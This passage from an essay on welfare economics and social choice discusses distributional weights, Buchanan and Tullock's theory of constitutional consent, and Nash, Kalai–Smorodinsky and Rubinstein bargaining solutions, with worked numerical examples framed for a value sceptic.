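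The exponent measures how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates between 1.0 and 1.5. At 1.0, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, the poorer household's money counts 10 times as much as the richer household's, and at 1.5 it counts 32 times as much. The Treasury uses 1.0 to compare present with future consumption, and 1.3 to compare rich with poor.

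The figure of 1.3 comes from work by Richard Layard and colleagues, who compared people's incomes with how they rated their own happiness. Using these ratings to compare people requires assuming that seven out of ten means much the same for a rich person as for a poor one. Robbins would have called that assumption a convention. But leaving out the weights has the same effect as setting the exponent to zero, so it does not avoid the problem.

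American guidance has moved the other way. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal government's instructions for analysing regulations, added the option of weights based on the marginal utility of income. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew that version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Under the 2003 version, agencies describe who gains and who loses separately from the main total, in which every dollar counts equally. Blomquist, in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, had recommended a similar separation so that decision-makers could see changes in efficiency and in distribution and weigh them themselves. Somebody still has to choose the weights, but the separation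 makes that choice easier to see.

### Whether losses even out

In 1941 Hicks gave another defence of making changes without compensating the losers. If a society consistently makes changes that pass the test, people who lose from one change will gain from others, and nearly everyone should be better off in the long run. The American judge Richard Posner later gave a similar defence of legal rules that maximise wealth. A rule that denies compensation to some accident victims may also lower insurance premiums, which compensates drivers in advance.

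This argument appeals to each person's own interests, so a value sceptic can use it. But it also depends on facts, and the British economist Ian Little objected in 1950 that nothing guarantees them. According to HET Website's summary of his point, the change that would make up for a person's loss may never come.

To see how quickly the losses would even out, suppose that each decision brings Cleo an average gain of 10 euros, with a standard deviation of 100, and that the results of different decisions are independent. After *n* decisions, her expected total gain is 10*n* euros, with a standard deviation of 100√*n*. If her total roughly follows a bell curve, she has a 46% chance of losing from a single decision, a 16% chance of being behind after 100 decisions and a 0.08% chance after 1,000. In a country of 60 million people like her, about 47,000 would still be behind after 1,000 decisions,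 which is a small share but enough to prevent unanimity.

The result depends much more on the average than on the number of decisions. If Cleo loses 10 euros on average, her chance of being ahead falls as decisions accumulate, to only 0.08% after 1,000. This could easily happen to poor people when officials add up unweighted euros. If they have to route planes over either a rich district or a poor one, and people in both would pay the same share of their income for quiet, they will choose the poor district every time.

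To support the defence, researchers would have to follow the same people, or at least the same kinds of people, through a long series of decisions. They would have to show that each group gains on average, including people who are poor or live where losses are common, and that losing from one decision doesn't make people more likely to lose from the next. Studies that evaluate policies one at a time, such as Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's review of 133 American policies, don't provide this evidence. Researchers would also have to check for losses too large to make up within a lifetime. A farmer who loses his land to a reservoir at 60 may not live long enough for later projects to make up for it.

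The defence also needs a comparison with other rules. Cleo may gain overall under the Kaldor test but gain more under a rule that makes the gainers compensate her whenever she loses. Posner's example is among the more convincing, because most drivers are about as likely to cause an accident as to suffer one, and they all pay premiums. A pedestrian who has never owned a car runs some of the same risks but saves nothing on insurance.

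## Agreeing on rules instead of on each decision

Hicks hoped that people who lose from one change would gain from others. If Cleo expects this for herself, she may accept in advance a rule that lets the group sometimes act against her wishes. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, built a theory of constitutions on this possibility. They require unanimity only for choosing the rules, and later decisions follow the rules everyone has accepted, such as majority voting. A decision that goes against Cleo is not a Pareto improvement, but adopting the rule that allowed it may have been one.

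### Two costs of a voting rule

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock ask how much agreement a rational person would want a rule to require. She expects to lose something whenever others make decisions she would have refused. Buchanan and Tullock call these expected losses external costs. The costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity.

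Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, and it takes more when more people have to agree. If a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100 and one voter asks too much for his support, its backers can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they can't, so everyone has a reason to hold out for more. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that people never manage to make as a drawback of requiring wider agreement. This partly answers Barry's complaint that a veto exposes people to harmful inaction, since the harm now counts against unanimity.

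A rational person adds the two costs and picks the rule with the lowest sum. Buchanan and Tullock drew the curves without numbers, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a village has 100 voters and a rule requires *k* of them to agree. Ana expects reaching agreement to cost her 10,000/(101 − *k*) euros over her lifetime. She expects being outvoted to cost her 4 × (100 − *k*) euros if the decisions are about street lamps, 25 × (100 − *k*) if they are about schools, and 100 × (100 − *k*) if they can take away people's land.

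| Votes needed | Cost of reaching agreement | Total cost, street lamps | Total cost, schools | Total cost, land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 496 | 2,575 | 10,000 |
| 51 | 200 | **396** | 1,425 | 5,100 |
| 81 | 500 | 576 | **975** | 2,400 |
| 91 | 1,000 | 1,036 | 1,225 | **1,900** |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Ana would choose a simple majority for street lamps, 81 votes for schools and 91 for land. Buchanan and Tullock also expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that threaten their property. Their example was zoning laws that required nearly all neighbouring owners to agree before a city could change a plot's permitted use. They saw no general reason to prefer a simple majority, which is the best rule for lamps only because of the numbers chosen here.

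Ana must also decide whether the village should make such decisions at all. If leaving schooling to each family would cost her 1,500 euros, she prefers public schools under any rule that requires between 48 and 93 votes. If fewer votes were required, she would be outvoted too often, and if more were required, reaching agreement would take the village too much effort. If leaving everyone's land alone would also cost her 1,500 euros, she will not let the village take land under any of these rules, because even the best one costs her 1,900 euros.

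As Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Rule of Unanimity*, Ana only weighs what she expects to gain when she is on the winning side against what she expects to lose when she is not. She doesn't have to compare her costs with Ben's, so Robbins's objection to interpersonal comparisons does not apply. But if Ben's costs differ from hers, he will want a different rule.

### When anyone might lose

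Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo face a long series of proposals, each of which gives 3 euros to two of them and takes 2 euros from the third. Under majority rule they all pass. If each person is equally likely to be the loser every time, and cares only about the average amount of money she can expect, majority rule gives her

(2/3) × 3 − (1/3) × 2 = 4/3 euros per decision.

All three therefore prefer majority rule to having no way to make these decisions together. Requiring unanimity without side payments would give them nothing, because the loser would veto every proposal. If the winners could compensate the loser, each of the three would gain the same average of 4/3 euros as under majority rule, minus the cost of haggling. So if haggling costs anything, they do better under majority rule.

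Majority rule looks less attractive if some proposals do more harm than good. Suppose that a quarter of them give 1 euro to two people and take 4 from the third, which is an average loss of 2/3 of a euro. Majority rule is then worth

(3/4) × (4/3) − (1/4) × (2/3) = 5/6 of a euro per proposal.

Under unanimity with side payments, the three would reject the harmful proposals and accept the good ones. If haggling over a good proposal costs each person *h* euros, the unanimity rule is worth (3/4) × (4/3 − *h*), or 1 − 3*h*/4, euros to each person. Majority rule is better only if *h* is more than 2/9, or about 22 cents.

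In a passage quoted in Berggren's *The Calculus of Consent at 50* (2012), Buchanan later described people who choose rules as standing behind a partial "veil of uncertainty". If a rule will last for many years, people can't foresee which side they will be on in most disputes, so they look for a rule that would suit them on either side. Jaquet's veil of ignorance, by contrast, requires people to imagine that they don't know who they are. Behind Buchanan's veil, Cleo knows who she is and what she wants, and is uncertain only about the future. This makes the argument much more useful to a value sceptic, because an adviser can give the real Cleo a hypothetical reason to accept majority rule.

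He may still have trouble giving her a reason to obey the rule when she loses, because an error theorist can't tell her that she has a duty to keep her agreement. But if refusing to pay the 2 euros would end the arrangement, she would give up an average of 4/3 euros on every later decision, so she should expect to gain by paying if at least two more decisions are likely to follow. If she expects no more, she needs some other reason to pay, such as a fine or a wish to be known as reliable. Buchanan accepted that the state would have to enforce the rules. According to Vanberg, he thought people could agree to rules while knowing that those rules would sometimes coerce them.

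### When the veil is too thin

Now suppose that Cleo belongs to a minority that loses every vote. Majority rule costs her 2 euros per decision, so she refuses it. She doesn't need an equal chance of winning, though. If her chance of being the loser is *p*, she expects

3 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p* = 3 − 5*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 60%.

Even then, the three may disagree about which rule is best. Suppose that all the proposals are of the original kind, and that Cleo loses half the time while Ana and Ben each lose a quarter of the time. Majority rule then gives Cleo an average of 0.50 euros per decision and the others 1.75 euros each, so all three prefer it to having no common decisions. But if haggling costs each person less than 0.83 euros per decision, Cleo would do better under unanimity with the gains shared equally, while Ana and Ben would still prefer majority rule. Cleo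 therefore has a reason to hold out for unanimity, unless majority rule is the only option, in which case Cleo has a reason to accept it.

Buchanan and Tullock thought such conflicts would be milder over rules than over particular decisions. They compared people choosing a constitution to players who settle the rules of a game before they know which rules will favour them. The players may disagree, but mostly about how a rule would work, which discussion can help settle.

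They admitted that the comparison fails if people can predict who will win. They wrote that a dominant group in power would never have an economic motive to give everyone else an equal part in government. Their theory therefore has "little relevance" for a society with sharp divisions of class, race or religion in which one bloc is clearly dominant. They expected some movement between groups to keep coalitions from becoming permanent, and thought the theory fails completely only for people who "do not effectively form a 'society.'" This remark doesn't solve the problem for a permanent minority, which is subject to the majority's police and taxes whether or not we call the two groups one society.

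A constitution can give minorities some protection by requiring laws to treat everyone alike. Buchanan and Tullock noted that people have less to fear from being outvoted under general laws, so they can accept letting smaller majorities pass them. If laws can't single anyone out, Ana and Ben can't simply vote to take 2 euros from Cleo. But a general law can still affect people very differently. For example, a rule that everyone must speak the majority's language in court applies to all citizens but burdens only the minority.

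### Individuals as the source of value

The theory still has to explain why everyone must agree on the rules. If a majority could choose them, people would need another rule to authorise that majority, then another to authorise that rule, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock set this regress aside and assume unanimity at the constitutional stage.

Buchanan also had a philosophical reason, which he called normative individualism. Schubert (2005), in *A Note on the Principle of "Normative Individualism"*, defines it as the principle that only individuals' wishes should guide the evaluation of economic states and processes. He finds that economists who evaluate policies accept it almost universally, although few have examined it and most who did were sceptical. In passages collected in Vanberg's 2026 restatement, Buchanan calls individuals "the only ultimate source of value" and says they are entitled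 to choose the institutions they live under. He distinguishes normative individualism from methodological individualism, which explains what groups do by their members' choices and implies nothing about what anyone should do.

Normative individualists need not want as much personal freedom as possible. If everyone in a religious community has chosen its strict rules, Buchanan would still consider them sovereign, even though they have less liberty than their neighbours. He also held that majority rule is legitimate only if the people who live under it have agreed to it.

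An error theorist must reject normative individualism if it means that people are entitled to choose their rules, or that imposing rules on them is wrong. These judgements are supposed to apply even to a dictator who doesn't care about consent. The error theorist can accept the psychological claim that only individuals value anything, since a nation has no wants beyond those of its members. But this doesn't settle whose wants should prevail, since the dictator is an individual too.

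Vanberg reads Buchanan's "normative purpose" as settling only which question to study, namely how self-governing people should organise their common life if they want to achieve mutual gains. An error theorist can accept this reading, because she can study that question just as she can study how to win at chess without believing that winning is objectively good.

On this reading, however, the word "legitimate" loses much of its force. Vanberg also says that normative individualism requires legitimacy to come from voluntary agreement, but this is true by definition if "legitimate" just means "accepted by everyone". Telling a dictator that his constitution is illegitimate then only informs him that somebody has not accepted it.

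*The Calculus of Consent* has passages that support each reading. In the preface, Buchanan and Tullock call the book individualist only in the methodological sense and hope that it is reasonably free of value judgements. In Chapter 1, however, they say they will define "what we think a State ought to be". In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they accept that even economists who go no further than the Pareto principle rely on ethical precepts, though very weak ones.

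Buchanan needed a stronger precept to explain who would improve the rules. A better constitution benefits everybody, including people who did nothing to improve it, so each person has an incentive to leave the work to others. Vanberg recounts that Buchanan concluded citizens have an ethical obligation to take part in constitutional debate. An error theorist can't accept that there is such an obligation. She has to hope that enough people will take part because they enjoy it or are paid to.

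### Consent that nobody gave

The inhabitants of a large country have never all agreed to a constitution. Buchanan therefore often asked whether they could have agreed, a test he called conceptual unanimity.

Many rules can pass this test. If everyone in the village has the same costs as Ana, they would all rather have public schools under any rule requiring between 48 and 93 votes than have no public schools. They could therefore have agreed to any of these 46 rules, so showing that they could have agreed to the existing one does not show that it is better than the other 45.

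The result also depends on what we imagine people know. Cleo, who loses every vote, would have accepted majority rule if she had thought she was as likely to win as anyone else. An arrangement can therefore pass the test of conceptual unanimity even though the real Cleo rejects it, as can also happen with Jaquet's veil of ignorance.

Even a contract that all the founders signed would raise this problem for later generations. The founders may have been uncertain about their future positions, but their grandchildren may know exactly what positions they hold. In his 2006 paper on democracy, Vanberg acknowledges that most citizens are born into their polity and never expressly join it. He thinks they still own it, as members own a cooperative. But people usually choose to join a cooperative and can leave it fairly easily, whereas someone who wants to leave her country has to find another that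 will admit her.

In an essay for Econlib, the German philosopher Hartmut Kliemt describes a related objection by Anthony de Jasay, a libertarian critic of contract theories. Jasay argued that coercing a real person is just as coercive even if a fictitious person could have authorised it. He also feared that talk of consent works like a tranquilliser, because people who think they have agreed to the state's power may be less alert when it grows. Buchanan hoped instead that belief in a contract would help to keep governments within limits. Which of them was right is an empirical question, and Kliemt's essay offers no data on it.

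Kliemt (1994), in *The calculus of consent after thirty years*, endorses a partial defence of Buchanan and Tullock. They use the imagined choice to help people evaluate rules, and do not claim that it obliges anyone to obey. The objection that a fictitious contract can't bind real people therefore doesn't apply to them. This defence seems right, but it leaves the imagined choice with a modest role. It may help Cleo think about rules whose effects she can't predict, but she doesn't need to imagine that uncertainty if she can predict them.

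Vanberg rejects hypothetical contracts and relies instead on the agreement of actual citizens. This restores the link to people's own reasons, but it applies only to changes in the rules. Inherited rules stay in place unless citizens agree to change them, so his approach has all the difficulties of taking the status quo as the baseline.

### Where the veto comes from

Kliemt accepts much of Buchanan and Tullock's method, but he objects to its starting point. He imagines Robinson Crusoe, Friday and Saturday living on an island without laws. If Friday and Saturday agree to drain a meadow, Crusoe may dislike the result, but he has no veto. To give him one, the three would need a rule that forbids draining the meadow until everybody consents. In *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (Liberty Matters, 2015), Kliemt says that Buchanan and Tullock in effect start from a world in which everything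 is forbidden unless all allow it. In such a world, the group already has authority over what its members do. Kliemt argues that Buchanan and Tullock never derive this authority from individual preferences, so their theory rests on a collectivist premise.

The own-reasons argument has the same gap, and Buchanan and Tullock's cost analysis doesn't fill it. The analysis explains why people who already have vetoes might trade them for majority rule, but not why a powerful group should grant vetoes.

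Kliemt proposes treating the founding of a society like the founding of a club. The people who want to join do so, and the others stay out. He finds a precedent in Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote that those who oppose the social contract don't invalidate it but become foreigners among the citizens. This approach suits an error theorist better, because nobody needs a veto before the club exists. But it protects outsiders less. If Ana and Ben form a club that takes 2 euros from Cleo at every meeting, the club has the consent of all its members, because Cleo isn't one of them.

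Kliemt (2023), in *The logical foundations of constitutional democracy between legal positivism and natural law*, also compares Buchanan with the legal positivists, who identify law by how people made it and not by whether it is just. Buchanan partly agrees with them, since he would accept a law with any content if everyone agreed to it. But he adds that a rule is not law unless unanimous agreement to it is at least conceivable. Kliemt likens this requirement to natural law theory, which holds that a sufficiently unjust rule is not law, and calls Buchanan's position a hybrid of the two.

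A positivist would call a rule law if police and courts enforce it, even if it fails Buchanan's test. To deny that such a rule is law, Buchanan needs a standard that doesn't depend on what officials do. Kliemt traces this standard to Immanuel Kant's ideal of respect between persons. He calls Buchanan's efforts to build it into economics without imposing it as a personal value "ultimately futile". Kliemt, a friend of Buchanan's who helped edit his collected works, still uses the label "Bu-Kantian" for Buchanan's universalism in Yay (2025), *An Interview with Hartmut Kliemt on James M. Buchanan Opera Omnia*.

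One reply is to treat Buchanan's ideal as a goal that his readers may or may not share, as Berggren does. He reads *The Calculus of Consent* as assuming freedom as an end and working out the means to it, and he notes that someone with other ends could use the same tools. This reading keeps the economic analysis, as Vanberg's does, but it gives up the claim that rules without consent lack authority over people who don't share the goal.

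In his 2015 essay, Kliemt considers a unanimity rule with vetoes more coherent than a view he finds among sceptical economists. They assume that people should tolerate one another because nobody can know what is morally right. He calls this inference a fallacy, and an error theorist should agree, because if there are no moral facts, it is not a fact that imposing one's values on others is wrong. A sceptic who wants people to live by rules that everyone accepts can say that she wants this and look for others who want it too.

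## Choosing among outcomes that cannot be improved for everyone

People who agree on a change may still disagree about how to share its gains. The 90-euro road gave Ana, Ben and Cleo a total gain of 30 euros, which taxes in proportion to benefit split into 15, 10 and 5. Taxes of 50, 30 and 10 would have given each of them 10, and other taxes would have given Ana 28 and Ben and Cleo 1 each. All three would prefer any of these packages to no road, but switching from one package to another would leave somebody with less money. The packages are therefore all Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto principle ranks none above any other.

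Economists call the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes the Pareto frontier. It often contains a continuous range of outcomes. For example, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study how an AI company and a firm that adapts its model bargain over revenue. They find that under fairly general conditions, every split between the two parties' favourites is Pareto-optimal, as long as both prefer it to no deal.

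### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) presents a way to pick a single outcome from the frontier. It describes a situation by the set of feasible outcomes, each written as a pair of utility numbers, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Either party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing, but any other outcome needs both to agree, so the model includes the veto rule. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one feasible outcome for every such problem.

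Nash assumed that the two parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which leaves out threats.

Suppose Ana and Ben have to share one unit of some good, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ana's utility is her share, *x*, and Ben's is the square root of his, √(1 − *x*). These utilities represent how each person ranks both outcomes and gambles. Ana is indifferent between half the unit and a coin toss for all of it. Ben is indifferent between a quarter of the unit and the same coin toss, because √(1/4) = 1/2. He therefore dislikes risk more than she does. We can learn this by offering them gambles, without comparing Ana's satisfaction with Ben's. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs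 2008) uses the same utilities for the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff.

### Four rules and one unit to share

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed the main alternative to Nash's solution in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), and Kalai proposed the egalitarian solution in 1977. In the formulas below, *u* is a person's utility from the agreement, *d* is their utility if bargaining fails, and *a* is the most utility they could get from an agreement that leaves the other person no worse off than if bargaining failed.

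- **Nash solution:** choose the outcome with the largest product of gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution:** give both people the same fraction of the largest gain they could have hoped for, so that (*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*a*₂ − *d*₂), and make that fraction as large as possible.
- **Egalitarian solution:** give both people the same gain, so that *u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂, and make it as large as possible.
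- **Unweighted sum:** choose the outcome with the largest *u*₁ + *u*₂.

For Ana and Ben, the product *x*√(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 2/3. Each of them can get a utility of at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both require *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives Ana 0.618. The sum *x* + √(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 0.75.

| Rule | Ana's share | Ana's share if we double Ben's utility numbers | Ana's share if she keeps 0.2 when talks fail |
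|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.694 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0.725 |
| Unweighted sum | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, because 2√(1 − *x*) ranks every outcome and every gamble as before. It doubles the product for every split, so the same split still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also stays the same, because Ben's gain and his largest possible gain both double. But the egalitarian solution now requires *x* = 2√(1 − *x*), which raises Ana's share to 0.828. Maximizing the unweighted sum now gives her nothing, because any share she received would lower Ben's number by more than it raised hers.

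The egalitarian solution and the unweighted sum therefore need an interpersonal comparison, so someone has to specify how many of Ana's units are worth one of Ben's. The other two solutions don't need this. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and Bill gains 12 units while Jack gains 5. We can't conclude that Bill did better out of the trade, because Nash chose both scales arbitrarily.

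The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still need more information than the Pareto principle, which uses only the order in which people rank outcomes. Kıbrıs explains a 1969 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley that makes this hard to avoid. Suppose both people's utilities equal their shares, so the two numbers on the frontier always add up to 1. Replacing each of Ana's numbers *u* with √*u*, and each of Ben's with 1 − √(1 − *u*), changes neither person's order of preference. The new numbers still add up to 1, so the problem is numerically the same as before, and a rule that uses only orderings must pick the same pair of numbers. But the half-and-half split has changed from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.71 and 0.29, so the rule can't consistently pick that split. The only outcomes whose numbers don't change are those in which one person takes everything and the one in which they fail to agree.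 With more than two people, or a finite list of options, rules that use only orderings can do better.

### The conditions behind each solution

Nash did not simply propose multiplying the gains. He listed four conditions and proved that only his solution meets them all:

- **No waste:** the solution is Pareto-optimal.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people get the same utility.
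- **Scale invariance:** the agreement doesn't depend on the scale used for either person's utility.
- **Contraction independence:** if some options disappear, but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice.

The proof is short enough to follow with Ana and Ben's numbers. The Nash solution gives them utilities of 0.667 and 0.577.

1. Divide all of Ana's numbers by 0.667 and all of Ben's by 0.577. By scale invariance this makes no difference to the agreement, and the Nash solution is now the pair 1 and 1.
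2. On the new scales, no feasible pair adds up to more than 2.
3. Imagine a larger problem in which every pair that adds up to 2 or less is feasible. It looks the same from both sides, so symmetry and the no-waste condition select 1 and 1.
4. Remove the options that Ana and Ben don't really have. The pair 1 and 1 is still available, so by contraction independence it remains the choice.

Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the last condition. Suppose Ana can't use more than two thirds of the unit. The Nash solution still gives her two thirds, so she gets the most she can use and only Ben gets less than his maximum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes her lower maximum into account and gives her 0.48 of the unit.

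The Nash solution can also leave someone worse off when new opportunities appear. Suppose two people can choose among three deals, or draw lots between them. The deals give them utilities of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.75 each, and the Nash solution is 0.75 each. If a fourth deal then offers the first person 1 and the second 0.7, the Nash solution moves to that deal, so the second person loses even though all the old deals are still available. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both people's utilities would rise to 0.77.

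Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity condition: a person should not lose when new possibilities appear, provided the most the other person could hope for stays the same. Only their solution meets this condition and Nash's first three. The egalitarian solution meets a stronger condition, that nobody loses when more outcomes become possible. However, it is not scale invariant, and in some problems it selects an outcome where one person could still gain without the other losing.

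Other solutions come from other conditions. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes Nash's disputed condition and derives a class of solutions with Nash's at one extreme. Dropping symmetry allows an even wider range of solutions because, as Kıbrıs explains, we can then give each person's gain an exponent that represents bargaining power. If Ana's exponent is *p* and Ben's is 1 − *p*, her share is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which can be anything from 0 to 1. The other three conditions therefore put almost no limit on Ana's share, and the figure of two thirds depends on symmetry. Nash justified symmetry by assuming equal bargaining skill, a factual assumption that may be false.

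### What happens if talks fail

If Ana can keep 0.2 of the unit when talks fail, her share under the Nash solution rises from 0.667 to 0.733. Any of the five baselines in the grain field example could serve as the disagreement point. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give more to people who would do well without a deal. Ana gains whether she saved her 0.2 or stole it. Kıbrıs notes that critics object to this feature of bargaining theory, which treats negotiations with the same utility numbers as the same problem, however else they differ.

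The unweighted sum ignores the disagreement point, so maximizing it can select an outcome that someone would refuse. If Ana could keep 0.8 by walking away, maximizing the sum would still give her only 0.75.

### Reading a solution as fair

A value sceptic can accept all these theorems, since they only show what follows from certain conditions. To recommend a solution to Ana and Ben, the sceptic also has to say why they should care about those conditions. Nash's wording doesn't settle why, since he wrote both about what rational people "should expect" to get, which sounds like a prediction, and about "fair bargains".

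Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives the Nash solution from a principle of justice named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. The principle says that one outcome is more just than another if it is better for both people, either as it stands or after their utilities are swapped. Combined with scale invariance, it rules out every split except the Nash solution, which has the largest product of utilities. For example, an equal split gives Ana 0.5 and Ben 0.707, while the Nash solution gives them 0.667 and 0.577. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 0.9, which doesn't affect his preferences, changes the equal split to 0.5 and 0.636 and the Nash solution to 0.667 and 0.520. Swapping the second pair gives 0.520 and 0.667, which is better for both people than the equal split. The same method can rule out any split if another has a larger product.

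An error theorist has no reason to accept the Suppes–Sen principle, which says that it makes no difference who gets which gain, because Ana and Ben care a great deal about who gets which. Mariotti's two premises are also hard to defend together. The Suppes–Sen principle involves swapping people's utilities, which makes sense only if Ana's 0.5 and Ben's 0.5 are comparable, but people usually defend scale invariance by saying that they are not.

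People who do believe in fairness may doubt that the Nash solution is fair. Ben gets only a third of the unit because he dislikes risk, and it is hard to see why he deserves less for that when the division involves no gamble. If he disliked risk more, and his utility were the fourth root of his share, he would get a fifth. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives him less because he dislikes risk, but the reduction is smaller.

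If an arbitrator announced that she would apply the Nash solution, the outcome might not be the Nash solution for people's true preferences, because they could gain by misstating how much they mind risk. Ben would raise his share from a third to a half by pretending not to mind it. Kıbrıs reports a result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian that each person's best strategy, whatever the other does, is to claim to mind risk as little as possible. When two people divide a single good, they then end up with equal shares.

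### Reading a solution as a prediction

A bargaining solution may instead describe what rational people would agree on if left to themselves. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein 1982), two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie. After each proposal, the other person accepts it or makes a counter-offer. Suppose each round of waiting reduces the value of any agreement to a fraction *δ* of what it was.

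1. Ana makes the first proposal and asks for *x*. She wants to leave Ben just enough that he won't reject it.
2. If Ben did reject it, he would have to offer Ana enough to keep her from waiting another round for *x*, which means a share of *δx*.
3. Ben would then keep 1 − *δx*, but a round later. He accepts Ana's proposal if √(1 − *x*) is at least *δ*√(1 − *δx*).
4. Ana asks for the most that Ben will accept, which is *x* = (1 − *δ*²)/(1 − *δ*³).

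If they lose 10% of the value with each round they wait, Ana gets 0.701. If they lose 1%, she gets 0.670. As the loss per round approaches zero, her share approaches two thirds, which is the Nash solution. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that this convergence is general. The two people reach the Nash solution without caring about fairness or Nash's conditions.

This reading suits a value sceptic best. An adviser can tell Ana to accept two thirds because she won't get more by holding out, and tell Ben the same about his third. Both reasons are hypothetical. If both people have good grounds to expect the same result from further bargaining, the own-reasons argument can justify recommending one Pareto-optimal outcome over another to everyone, which it could not do before.

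The predicted split depends heavily on how much each person loses by waiting. If Ana and Ben both cared only about quantity, but each round of delay reduced the value of a share by 2% for her and 1% for him, she would get about a third even if she made the first offer. Someone who urgently needs the money therefore does badly. Rubinstein also considers people who lose a fixed amount with each round. If the person who makes the first offer loses less per round, she gets everything, however small the difference.

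Other procedures lead to other outcomes. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a mechanism that leads to the Nash solution if people can't revise their claims and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) surveys dozens of such results, including a model whose outcomes don't approach any known solution. The outcome also depends on what happens while people disagree. In *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model*, the parties' payoffs during a dispute depend on how they treat each other, as in a strike. If they are patient enough, many outcomes are possible, including long, wasteful delays, even though the parties are fully rational.

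So an adviser has to know how Ana and Ben will bargain before he can tell them what to expect. If he doesn't know and chooses the Nash solution because he thinks rational people would reach it, he is guessing how they will bargain.

### Reading a solution as a convention

Binmore, a British economist, later developed a different account, summarised in *Natural Justice* (2005). He thinks that people's sense of fairness evolved because it helped them settle quickly on one of the many stable ways of living together. He also thinks that culture gives people a shared standard for comparing one another's gains. Where no outside power enforces agreements, he expects people to reach something like the egalitarian solution, with gains measured by that standard.

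This would let a value sceptic use an interpersonal comparison without claiming that it is true. If everyone in Ana and Ben's village counts Ben's gains double, that is a fact about the village. The egalitarian solution then gives Ana 0.828. In a village that compared their gains differently, she might get half.

A simple game explains why people follow such customs. Ana and Ben each demand a share of one unit at the same time. If their demands add up to no more than one, each gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. If custom gives Ana 0.6, Ben will demand 0.4, so she would get nothing if she demanded more than 0.6 and would get a smaller share if she demanded less. Each therefore has a hypothetical reason to follow the custom as long as the other does. But the same is true of a custom that gives Ana 0.9 or 0.1.

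Which division evolution favours depends on how people depart from custom. Serrano contrasts two models. Peyton Young found in 1993 that societies settle on the Nash solution in the long run if people's departures don't depend on how well they have been doing. Hwang and colleagues found in 2018 that societies settle on the egalitarian solution if how well people have been doing affects their departures.

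A sceptic who relies on convention can advise Ben to accept his customary share, but she cannot give him a reason to keep the custom if he could get enough people to change it.

### Gauthier's morality from bargaining

The philosopher David Gauthier, who disputed Buchanan's view of slavery, had a more ambitious aim. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that people who care only about their own ends would agree to moral rules and then keep them. If he succeeded, a value sceptic has hypothetical reasons to follow much of what people call morality.

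Gauthier's solution measures how much each person concedes, as a fraction of the gain they could have hoped for:

concession = (*a* − *u*)/(*a* − *d*).

He argued that rational bargainers would make the largest concession as small as possible. For two people, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Ana and Ben each concede 0.382, and under any other split one of them would concede more. Under the Nash solution, for instance, Ben would concede 0.423.

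Gauthier also argued that people have reason to keep such agreements, because others will make profitable deals with someone who is disposed to cooperate with other cooperators, but not with a known cheat. This works only to the extent that others can tell whether someone has that disposition. If Ben can cheat without anyone finding out, he still has a reason to cheat.

Gauthier's starting point is harder for a sceptic to accept. He required a disagreement point that excluded anything people had gained by worsening the position of others, rather than one that included whatever they could hold by force. He argued that victims would have no reason to keep agreements that rested on such gains. But victims often do have a reason, because the stronger party will hurt them if they refuse. A slave owner who can maintain his position has no hypothetical reason to bargain as though he couldn't.

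Gauthier's claim about how rational people bargain is also open to question. When delay reduces the value of an agreement only slightly, Ana can expect about 0.667 in Rubinstein's model, so she would have no reason to settle for the 0.618 that Gauthier's principle gives her.

### Bargaining over which solution to use

Even if Ana and Ben want to settle their dispute with a bargaining solution, they have to agree on which one. Of the four rules, Ana likes the unweighted sum best and the Nash solution next, while Ben prefers the other two. They could use a bargaining solution to choose among the rules, but they would have to agree on that solution as well, and so on without end.

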